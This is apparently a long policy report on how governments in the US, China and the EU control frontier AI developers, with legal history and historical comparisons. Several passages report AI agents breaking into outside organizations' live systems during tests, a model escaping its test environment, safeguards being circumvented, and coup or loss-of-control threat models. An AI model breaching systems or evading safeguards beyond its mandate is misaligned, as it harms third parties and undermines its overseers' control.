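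A later president would inherit the shares and any influence that came with them. Doug Farrar, a former Biden administration official, said the growing stakes in AI suppliers could be an "important point of leverage", especially for a Democrat who wanted to regulate the industry seriously (Cato Institute).

### The case for a single government project

A minority stake would leave AI developers as private companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the government to go further, and in *Situational Awareness* he forecast a single state project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined the labs and cloud companies joining it more or less voluntarily, in an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with defence contractors than to a seizure by soldiers.

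Aschenbrenner's main concern was security. He thought that AI far more capable than people would determine which country was militarily dominant, and that start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies. The government has secure facilities, staff with security clearances and intelligence agencies that can warn of an attack. He also thought that such a powerful technology should be under the control of an elected president, with a military chain of command and established checks, rather than a company's chief executive.

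Supporters of nationalization can also argue for it on safety grounds. Competing labs have a reason to release a model before they understand it, because a rival may release one first. A single project could stop to fix a problem without losing customers to another American company, and it could put the country's best safety researchers to work on the same model.

A government project could also pool computing power. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that a project given a share of the economy similar to the Apollo programme's could train a model with about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 by the end of 2027. This argument is now somewhat weaker because the biggest technology companies spent roughly $800 billion on data centres in 2026 without a national project, according to WFTV.

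A federal advisory commission on China urged Congress in November 2024 to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the Energy Department's data and supercomputers to apply AI to science. His administration compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it works with private AI companies without having taken any of them over.

### The case against it

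The Manhattan Project is not a reassuring precedent for security, because Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb despite armed guards, isolated sites and strict rules about who could know what. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thought a single project would have fewer places to protect but would also attract more determined attacks. On balance they opposed a single project, mainly because it would concentrate too much power.

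The safety argument depends on what other countries do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a US project to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. If the technology offered decisive military power, China would have good reason to race harder or attack the project. The United States might then have one cautious project at home but face much more pressure to hurry. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised similar worries in a 2025 report on AI governance, which also warned that a government racing for superintelligence could lose control of it.

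Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to find. Amazon's researchers were able to find a way around Fable's safeguards because they had access to a rival company's product. A classified project could hire its own critics, but they would work for the organization they were criticizing, and outsiders could not check their findings.

The most serious objection to nationalizing AI is that it could help a leader seize power illegally. Such a leader normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough of them can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do much of these people's work and remove this protection. If one project had the only advanced models, whoever controlled it would face no rival with comparable AI. A private company could create the same danger if it got far enough ahead. Several competing developers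 under the same laws seem safer than a public or private monopoly, provided that none gets too far ahead.

Other critics care more about innovation. The R Street Institute argues that officials would choose which companies and designs to support, and that companies would spend their effort pleasing those officials. Adam Thierer, a technology analyst there, has long defended "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking first. The institute cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airlines' routes and fares for decades, as a warning. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter chose to run the board, concluded that it protected airlines from competition so thoroughly that Congress should abolish it.

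The R Street Institute treats every form of public ownership as a step in the same direction, which makes its argument less precise. A passive 5% stake would not let officials choose which models a company builds. The institute's warning applies better to golden shares, because the White House has already used its golden share in U.S. Steel to keep open a plant the company wanted to idle. A similar veto over an AI company could let officials influence its models' output on politics. The institute prefers broad taxes and general regulations to government ownership.

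A takeover might also ruin what the government wanted to acquire. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former technical employee of a leading AI lab who writes as jhallard, describes a scenario in which the government forces a lab to remove its model's refusals. The staff obey but work more slowly, and a few senior researchers leave. Others have to take over their work, investors grow nervous, and the lab struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered. The government rescues the lab in exchange for board seats and more security rules, which slow it down further, and ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind.

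This is a thought experiment, and jhallard assumes at almost every step that things go badly. It also describes one coerced lab whose competitors stay free to hire its staff. If the government took over every American lab at once, researchers would have fewer places to go, though they could still leave the field or move abroad. Some might also work harder for a national project they believed in, as many scientists did during the Second World War. The scenario is a more convincing argument against coercing a single unwilling lab than against a national project with broad support.

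### Youngstown and the duty to pay

A president who wanted to take over an AI company against its will would need Congress's help. The leading case arose in April 1952, during the Korean War, when steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running the mills under government instructions.

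The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to issue such an order had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither gave Truman that power. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize factories in labour disputes but rejected the idea. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but Truman had not used its procedure, and Congress let that power lapse the following year.

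Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized an action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the president acted against its wishes. Congress has not authorized the president to seize AI companies, and because it let the requisition power lapse, it would be harder to argue that it had merely failed to consider such seizures. Government lawyers could argue that superintelligence was a graver emergency than a steel shortage, but Truman lost even though the country was at war.

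Congress could pass a law to nationalize the labs, as it did with nuclear materials and plants in 1946. The Fifth Amendment would then require the government to pay "just compensation", which normally means the market price. Trained parameters and secret methods would probably count as property, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can. The government may also owe money for a temporary takeover, as it did after seizing coal mines during the Second World War.

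Buying OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $2.35 trillion, based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation and the roughly $1.5 trillion that investors thought Anthropic was worth when it listed. That is a little under half of what the federal government collects in a year. Congress faced no comparable cost in 1946, because the government had already paid for most of the nuclear industry. Under Sanders' plan, the government would also have to pay for the shares it received if courts saw their transfer as a taking of property, although Congress might try to design the transfer as a tax.

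Justice William Douglas connected the two requirements in his *Youngstown* opinion. The government must pay for what it seizes, and only Congress can authorize the spending, so he concluded that only Congress could authorize the seizure. Regulation, by contrast, usually requires no compensation even when it lowers a company's value. The government paid Anthropic nothing for the 18 days its models were under export controls.

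Trump's stakes avoided these obstacles because the companies agreed to them. According to Lawfare, the administration has a plausible legal basis for most of its deals, since the relevant laws are broad and do not expressly forbid it from accepting shares. Only the Development Finance Corporation has clear permission from Congress to buy shares, and only as a minority investor. A 1945 law may prevent agencies from acquiring control of companies without specific authority. But a company that has just agreed to a deal is unlikely to challenge it in court, even if it agreed under pressure.

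A competitor, or a company that lost a licence for refusing to hand over shares, might sue. Congress could also forbid agencies to demand shares in exchange for grants or permits. Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and some of them plan to investigate the deals. But several former Biden officials want to replace Trump's improvised portfolio with a permanent federal investment fund.

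## China and the European Union: legal power over the release of models

When the Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, no law specified how safe Anthropic's models had to be. China and the European Union have published rules on releasing AI models. A Chinese company must satisfy regulators before it offers a chatbot to the public. In the EU, a developer can release a model without asking permission, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can then investigate the model and call for its withdrawal.

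### How a Chinese company gets a chatbot approved

China's basic rules on generative AI are the *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services for the public in mainland China, so a company can build a model for research or its own use without following them.

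A company that wants to launch a chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

1. It works out whether its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". Officials read this phrase broadly enough to cover almost any general chatbot.
2. It tests its training data and the model's answers, and writes a safety assessment.
3. It files the assessment with the CAC's provincial office, which passes the application to the national regulator.
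4. It registers its algorithm separately, with a description of how it works.
5. After approval it launches the service and monitors what the model produces.

The Library of Congress (2023) traces the assessment and the algorithm filing to Article 17 of the Measures. A company that builds an app on another firm's approved model usually needs only a shorter local registration.

For the second step, companies follow *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, available in translation from ETO AGORA. It lists 29 types of prohibited content, from inciting the overthrow of the state to discrimination and leaking trade secrets. Staff must check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable. They must also put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and 90% of its answers must pass. The model must refuse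 at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every political question.

After launch, the company is responsible for the chatbot's output, which must reflect "core socialist values". If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

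In practice, filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) works like a licence. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, after receiving approval. By the end of 2024, the CAC had accepted filings for 302 services.

Companies had some say in the rules. The April 2023 draft would have required a security assessment for every public service, but the final version required one only for services that might influence public opinion. The law firm Han Kun (2023) found the final text more tolerant of immature technology and more concerned with encouraging innovation than the draft.

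### ByteDance and Alibaba withdraw their AI companions

In April 2026 the CAC issued rules for services that imitate a human personality, to take effect on 15 July. Providers must warn users against excessive use and intervene when someone seems addicted. They may not generate content that provokes extreme emotions in minors or encourages dependence that damages real relationships, and they may not train models on sensitive conversations.

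ByteDance announced that Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, would shut down its feature for creating custom characters on the day the rules took effect. Alibaba planned to shut down Qwen's human-like agents earlier, on 10 July, and Tencent had already withdrawn Yuanbao's in June, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*.

The rules, as the press described them, restrict custom characters but don't ban them. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. The company seems to have decided that complying would be easier in a small, specialized product than in a chatbot with more than 300 million monthly users. Some companies complained that rigid rules would hold back innovation. The rules' defenders can point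 to the United States, where families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over chatbots that they say encouraged emotional dependence and, in some cases, suicide.

### One per cent and a seat on the board

The Chinese state also owns small stakes in some Internet companies. In 2020 a state-backed investor paid about 10.7 million yuan, roughly $1.5 million, for 1% of a company that operates the social network Weibo in China. According to Weibo's filings, the investor can appoint one of the company's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and financing. The following year another state-backed investor bought 1% of the ByteDance subsidiary that runs Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and received one of its three board seats. State-backed funds later took similar stakes in units of Alibaba and Tencent.

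These stakes give the state more influence than their size suggests. The US government owns nearly 10% of Intel and has no board seat, whereas a 1% stake can give the Chinese state a director who takes part in a company's decisions. But regulators can already make a Chinese company remove content or suspend a service, so a state-appointed director is probably most useful for learning the company's plans early. There seems to be no public case of such a director blocking the release of an AI model.

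### China reverses the sale of Manus

Manus, which began as a Chinese start-up, makes an AI agent that can carry out tasks such as market research with little supervision. After raising $75 million in May 2025 in a round led by the American firm Benchmark, it closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, which helped it avoid US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI (China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026)). Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion.

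In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese laws on export control, technology transfer and overseas investment. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, later ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Meta had insisted that the deal was legal, but on 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. It warned that some users might lose their data, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

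The Financial Times, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the planning agency summoned Manus founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing in March, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country. They had not been charged with anything, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. Manus confirmed the end of the Meta deal, but the report of the travel ban relies on unnamed sources.

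Evidence for wider travel limits is weaker. In 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Neither report described a general ban, and both relied on unnamed sources.

If the report about the founders is right, China's published rules describe only part of the state's power. A company can read the filing requirements in advance, but Xiao and Ji could hardly have foreseen that selling a Singapore-based company would leave them unable to go home.

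### Open-weight models and the limits of Chinese control

The Interim Measures regulate services and do not expressly require approval to publish a model's trained parameters. Chinese companies have made different choices about publishing their models, which suggests that they are making their own commercial decisions. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify it. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued that closed models were better, but the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly that June, after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but kept some of the most capable ones closed.

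The Chinese government has good reasons to allow the release of open models. They attract foreign users who might otherwise depend on American companies, and The Cairo Review reports that the body supervising China's state-owned enterprises wants them to collaborate more on open-source AI. But the state could probably stop publication. Its list of restricted technology exports has included some kinds of AI since 2020, and officials could extend it.

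Chinese regulators could not do much about models already published. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors forbid, and neither DeepSeek nor the Cyberspace Administration of China could prevent it.

The most obvious objection to the Chinese system is that it makes companies censor political speech. The criteria are also vague, because the 90% pass rate depends on who decides which answers reflect socialist values. A company that disagrees with the regulator has little chance of winning in court. The Cairo Review adds the practical objection that gradual "over-steering" could drive away talented people and discourage experiments.

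Defenders can reply that the procedure is at least familiar and that hundreds of services have passed it. Chinese developers have also remained competitive under these rules, though Kimi K3 trailed the best closed American models in the British and American tests of July 2026. American investment rules also gave Manus a reason to leave, so its departure supports the warning about over-steering less clearly than it seems to. Beijing's treatment of the company may do more harm than the filing rules, since founders now know that moving abroad may not free them to sell to a foreign buyer.

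A Chinese developer decides what to build, whether to publish the parameters and how to sell its product, but it needs approval to offer a chatbot to the public in China. It may also need the state's consent to sell the whole company to a foreign buyer.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Every developer must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and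 protect the models from theft.

The rules apply to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, even if the models are free. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk.

The AI Office, a part of the Commission, uses four main powers:

| Provision | What the Commission can do | Limit or protection for the developer |
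|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Ask for documents and other information | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Article 92 | Test a model, with access to its source code if necessary | The Commission must need the test to check compliance or investigate systemic risk |
| Article 93 | Request safety measures, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step must be "necessary and appropriate" |
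| Article 101 | Impose a fine | The developer can be heard first and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice |

The European Commission's *Article 93* uses the words "may request" for a withdrawal, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

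Article 93 also has a gap, because it sets no separate test for a withdrawal beyond what is necessary and appropriate, while safety measures require an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The Commission can also hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer and make the developer's promises legally binding. By contrast, no published procedure governed the promises that Anthropic made to get Fable back.

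### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models in use. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Some of the companies questioned were Chinese.

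OpenAI and Anthropic received particular attention because their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude had reached outside organizations' live systems. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

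On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said they had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that her officials had learned of some cases from the press. She said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She spoke of investigations as a possible next step, though some news reports already called the request an investigation. The Commission had not announced a fine or asked anyone to withdraw a model.

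### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers therefore doubt that it covers the break-ins. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, however, a Commission official says the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market.

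The official's reading makes sense as policy, but the legal text supports it less clearly. OpenAI did not plan a real-world test, and an accident does not obviously put a model on the market. The Commission would have a better argument about any model already on sale in Europe when it escaped, because its developer already had duties to control risks and report incidents.

If a developer keeps a model for its own use and never offers it in the EU, the Commission may also have no clear right to inspect it, however capable it is.

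Critics also doubt that the AI Office has enough staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on safety* gives a similar figure for safety staff across the whole office. The Commission is recruiting, and it can also consult a panel of 60 independent scientists and hire outside testers. These resources may be enough to check a few leading developers' own tests, but probably not to repeat them all.

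Companies complain that European regulation delays products and discourages investment. They can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new image-processing Llama model there, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Supporters of the EU's AI Act reply that it requires no approval before release and puts its heaviest duties on the few models that could do the most harm.

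European law therefore leaves a developer more control over a model's launch than Chinese law does. The developer chooses the date, the customers and the permitted uses, and can leave the European market if it dislikes the rules. But it risks a fine if it refuses a valid demand for information or access, which it could refuse without that risk under the voluntary American review.

### Military use falls outside both sets of rules

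The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sells a model to the public, the Act still covers the model's civilian use, but the Commission cannot use the Act to decide whether an army may let that model choose targets. National governments decide that under other laws, and a developer can try to negotiate limits in its contract, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

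China's Interim Measures do not regulate military use either, because they apply only to services offered to the public. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI labs were deeply involved in the country's military industry, although a US official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military. The Review says that, in official Chinese thinking on military AI, the state has the final authority. A Chinese company that publicly refused the army on Anthropic's terms would be challenging that authority, and would have much less protection from the courts than Anthropic.

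## What the cases share and where they differ

Private developers kept a great deal of say over some of these technologies and almost none over others. The table lists conditions that might explain the difference, as they stood when control of each technology was most in dispute.

| Case | Who paid for development | Scarce physical input | Developers | Foreign substitutes | Main instruments | Say the developers kept |
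|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy, 1942–1964 | The government | Uranium and enrichment plants | One state programme with contractors | Soviet and British programmes | Ownership, then licences | How to build the plants and when to quit; from 1954, whether to build reactors |
| Aircraft, 1917 | Private inventors and firms | None | Several | Yes, in Europe | Threat to take patents, large orders | Design, but not who built it |
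| Communications satellites, 1960–1965 | AT&T and NASA | Rockets, which the government controlled | Three main ones | None | Launch agreements, Comsat's charter | Design; AT&T could not run the business alone |
| Imaging satellites since 1992 | Firms, with large government orders | Rockets | A few | Few at first, many by 2020 | Licences, purchases, requests | Most sales in peacetime |
| Starlink since 2022 | SpaceX, with government contracts | Satellites and rockets, which SpaceX owns | One | None comparable | Contracts | Where and how the service works; disputed for Starshield |
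| Cryptography, 1976–2000 | The government in secret, then universities and firms | None | Many | 394 foreign products by 1994 | Export controls, voluntary key escrow | Nearly everything at home, much less abroad |
| Genetic engineering since 1973 | Government grants, then firms | None for most work | Many | Yes | Grant conditions, product approval | Choice of projects; no medicine sold without approval |
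| Internet since 1995 | The government, then firms | Network lines | Many | Few at first | Privatization, wiretap and data orders | Almost every release |
| Frontier AI in the US, 2026 | Private investors | Advanced chips | A handful | Chinese models, many with open weights | Export order, supplier exclusion, voluntary tests | Release and permitted uses, unless an agency steps in |

Who paid for a technology explains little about who ends up controlling it. Public money led to a state monopoly over nuclear energy, but to private industries in genetic engineering and on the Internet. AT&T spent more than $50 million on Telstar and still lost the satellite business to Comsat.

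Whether a technology needs a scarce physical input matters more, and so does who owns that input. The government held the enriched uranium and, in the early 1960s, the rockets, so it could set terms before a company had anything to sell. A cryptographer needed only a computer and published mathematics. SpaceX owns the scarce equipment behind Starlink, so armies have to negotiate with the company.

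Foreign substitutes weaken controls slowly. The US government kept most of its limits on encryption for about six years after a count found 394 foreign encryption products. Congress kept strict satellite rules from 1999 to 2013 despite European competition.

Having few developers can help either side. DuPont and SpaceX could bargain hard because the government had no alternative to them. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department needed only one letter to take two leading AI models offline, while officials trying to control encryption had to deal with hundreds of products.

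These comparisons are only suggestive. All of them concern American developers. Nuclear energy also had public funding, a scarce input and a single programme all at once, so we cannot tell from its history which mattered most.

### Leung's model of state, firms and researchers

Leung gives a more systematic account of how control changes as a technology matures. Her thesis covers "strategic general purpose technologies", which have great economic value, matter to national security and have uses across the economy. She studied aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. She also considered nuclear technology as a case, but rated it low on breadth of use.

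The model has three actors. The state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from the technology's risks. Firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue their research. Their options depend on research funding, the ability to innovate, rules and public concern. For instance, the state can use rules as a tool to constrain firms and researchers.

A technology goes through three phases. At first the government pays for most of the research, because nobody knows whether it will lead to products. Then companies see a market, private money comes in, and the technology spreads abroad. In the last phase a few large firms dominate the business and quarrel with the government, typically after an accident or misuse has frightened the public.

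Two actors cooperate when their goals agree and one has what the other lacks, and they clash when their goals differ and at least one can obstruct the other. As a technology matures, firms gain money and expertise, so the state needs them more. The state also worries more about foreign rivals and becomes more willing to restrict the firms. The model therefore predicts that the state's dependence on firms and its conflict with them will grow together.

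| Prediction as the technology matures | Aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography | AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The state depends more on firms' products | Held in all three | Yes; agencies used Claude in classified work |
| The state does more to stop firms spreading the technology | Held in all three | Yes; the June export order |
| Firms face more public anger for selling to the state | Cryptography only | Yes for Google in 2018 and OpenAI in 2026 |
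| State support matters less to researchers | Held in all three | Yes |
| The state does more to stop researchers spreading knowledge | Biotechnology and cryptography | Little sign of it in the US |
| Firms do more to support research | Held in all three | Yes |
| Researchers clash more with firms over ethics | Biotechnology only | At Google in 2018; in 2026 some staff at rival firms backed Anthropic |

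The middle column is weaker evidence than it appears, because Leung refined the model while studying those same cases. Events in AI after she finished in July 2019 are a fairer test. She predicted that AI firms would face tighter rules and more pressure to serve national defence, and that the state would use tools such as export controls. She expected some companies to face criticism and resistance from researchers, and others to sell to the state with little opposition. She also expected researchers to lose political influence.

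The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, the export order on Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's quick agreement with the Pentagon all fit these forecasts well. The forecast about researchers is harder to judge. Google's staff got the company out of Project Maven in 2018, but Google dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025.

The model is weaker at explaining why a company refuses military work. In the model, the main reason is fear of a public backlash, which describes Google in 2018 better than Anthropic in 2026. Dario Amodei's stated reasons concerned Claude's reliability and gaps in surveillance law.

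Leung's model also predicts conflicts but not who will win them. The government and the software industry fought harder over encryption in the 1990s, as the model predicts, but the government lost most of that fight. State control also doesn't rise steadily as a technology matures. Congress began loosening its control of nuclear energy in 1954. The rules on genetic engineering loosened in the late 1970s and tightened for dangerous pathogens after 2001.

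Leung explains most of her model's misses with three conditions it left out:

- whether the technology began with the military;
- whether firms can survive without the state as a customer;
- whether the public knows the firms and expects them to keep their distance from the state.

Aerospace companies depend on government orders, so they have little reason to refuse them, and few people expect them to. She classified AI as civilian in origin and thought a state might be slower to restrict such a technology, but three cases were too few to test the idea. She dated the start of AI's commercial phase to 2013. American export controls covered advanced chips in 2022 but did not cover a running model until 2026, which is at least consistent with her guess.

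### How often the government controls an invention

Another approach is to count. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of important technologies that appeared between 1880 and 2023, including the car, the laser and the first synthetic virus. A slightly adjusted version has 27.5 cases, and the US government controlled 7.7 of them, or 28%. (The fractions come from inventions that several parties shared. The digital computer of 1943 counts as one-third government-controlled.)

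A government counts as controlling a technology here only if, just before the technology first succeeds, it can make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. A joint project with a company can qualify, but the kind of regulatory power that the US government has over AI does not.

| Technologies | Cases | Government-controlled | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
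| Expensive (over $1 billion, scaled to today's economy) | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |
| From wartime or the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| From peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |

Of the 7.7 inventions the government controlled, its own staff completed most and contractors completed only 1.7. This count includes people on the Manhattan Project as government staff, so it does not show the kind of bargaining that DuPont did.

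Training a leading AI model is very expensive, so the expensive technologies may be the better guide. Suppose each of them counts three times as much as a cheaper one. The eight expensive cases then count as 24, and the three that the government controlled count as nine:

(9 + 4.7) ÷ (24 + 19.5) = 13.7 ÷ 43.5 ≈ 31%

Tripling the weight adds only about three percentage points, because most of the expensive technologies were not under US government control either.

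The weight of three is a guess, and the 38% rate depends on eight cases. One fewer case of government control would make the rate 25%, and one more would make it 50%. The gap between war and peace is also hard to interpret, because it mostly compares the years from 1914 to the end of the Cold War with all other years. Anything else that changed between those periods could be the cause.

The list is not a random sample either. It includes both a whole field, nanotechnology, and single experiments on viruses, and it omits the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the F-35 fighter. How a case is classified also depends on the moment chosen. The aeroplane counts as a private invention because the Wright brothers had no government ties when they built it, but fourteen years later the government pushed the owner of their patent into a patent pool on terms the owner had resisted.

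Still, such a sample can support the modest conclusion that the US government has controlled a substantial minority of important technologies when they first worked. There is no obvious downward trend, but the sample is too small to rule one out or to give a reliable probability for advanced AI. It also doesn't cover who controls a technology once people are using it, which has been the main dispute in most of the cases since the Second World War.

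### Does every strategic technology end under state authority?

Grogan (2026) makes the much stronger claim in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that governments have taken authority over the security uses of every dual-use technology (one with civilian and military uses) that materially changes the power of states. He argues that this holds whether the technology began in public or private hands, and whatever its developers intended.

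He cites nuclear technology, space launch, telecommunications, the Internet and cryptography. The Internet is the clearest example, since private companies run the public network while the US government operates separate classified networks. The 28% rate is consistent with his claim because it measures who controlled an invention at the start, while he is writing about who ends up controlling its military uses.

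The government largely gave up its limits on strong encryption, so cryptography looks like a counterexample. Grogan counts it as support, because officials classed encryption as a munition and demanded access to keys before the technology spread too widely for them to control. But he describes the key escrow demands as mandatory, although Clipper was voluntary. He also treats cryptography as a commercial invention, when the NSA dominated the field until the 1970s.

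His claim is nevertheless consistent with this case, because he limits it to national security applications. The US government kept the power to decide which ciphers protect its own military secrets and lost control only over everyone else's encryption, which falls outside the claim on this reading.

If "national security applications" covers only what a government's own forces use, the claim holds for any technology and implies almost nothing about a developer's freedom to sell to the public or to foreigners. If the term also covers what hostile states do with a technology, the claim is more substantial, but the cryptography case refutes it.

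The Starlink case fits poorly with Grogan's claim, even when the claim is read narrowly. In 2022 SpaceX decided whether Ukraine could use its service in an attack. By Musk's account, the US government could have overruled him, but it did not.

The Anthropic dispute only partly supports Grogan. One appeals court let the Pentagon exclude the company, but the Pentagon never got Claude without the two limits.

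### Private money and scarce chips

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The government therefore lacks the tool it used most on genetic engineering, which was to attach safety rules to research grants. But private funding also makes the labs vulnerable to official orders, which can damage investors' confidence. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the labs as commercially fragile because they depend on that confidence and raise and borrow far more than they earn.

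Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and they produced all 50 of the top-ranked models. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips needs 130–180 megawatts of electricity and costs $3–5 billion, which few organizations can afford. But the United States does not control the whole supply chain, because it depends on factories in Taiwan and on foreign machines for printing the circuits.

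The comparison with uranium has limits. Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would have more trouble detecting a hidden stock. One of the works Hatz reviews draws on the history of arms control to argue that governments might still be able to verify an agreement about chips more easily than one about software.

A given stock of chips also becomes more useful over time. Better training methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years a developer needs only an eighth as much. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen nearly as fast. Restrictions on chips may therefore keep a rival behind the leaders, but they are unlikely to keep it below the leaders' present level for long.

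Staying at the frontier is getting harder because the cost of a leading model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. Control over chips gives a government more influence over who leads than over who eventually catches up.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers controls access to it, as SpaceX does with Starlink. An open-weight model is more like a published cipher, which anyone can copy. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Cold War export controls covered machines and blueprints, whereas the June 2026 order covered access to a running service.

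Such an order cannot control copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and those people can also train away its safeguards. Even the export rule on model weights that the Commerce Department abandoned in 2025 applied only to closed models.

The better open models are, the more they weaken government control. In the British and American tests of July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. The best earlier open-weight model had scored 24%, and the leading closed models scored well above both. The benchmark is small, so these scores are imprecise. But for now, a government that can switch off the best closed models still controls capabilities that attackers cannot download.

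Governments can also act before and around a release by restricting chips, forbidding their own companies to publish a model, or stopping domestic firms from hosting a foreign one. Reports in July 2026 that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models divided the industry. The Little Tech Association wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and member companies to defend access to the models, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly on the other side.

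Both sides had commercial interests as well as security arguments. Free Chinese models compete with what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and they save smaller companies money. A restriction could keep law-abiding American firms from using the models, but it would do little to stop criminals or people abroad from using copies. Encryption controls had the same weakness in the 1990s.

### Depending on a few suppliers

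Open weights can also give a government more control, at least over its own systems. Grogan argues that an agency holding a model's parameters can keep using the model regardless of the developer's policies or finances. Unlike Ukraine, it would not depend on a supplier that can slow the service during a battle.

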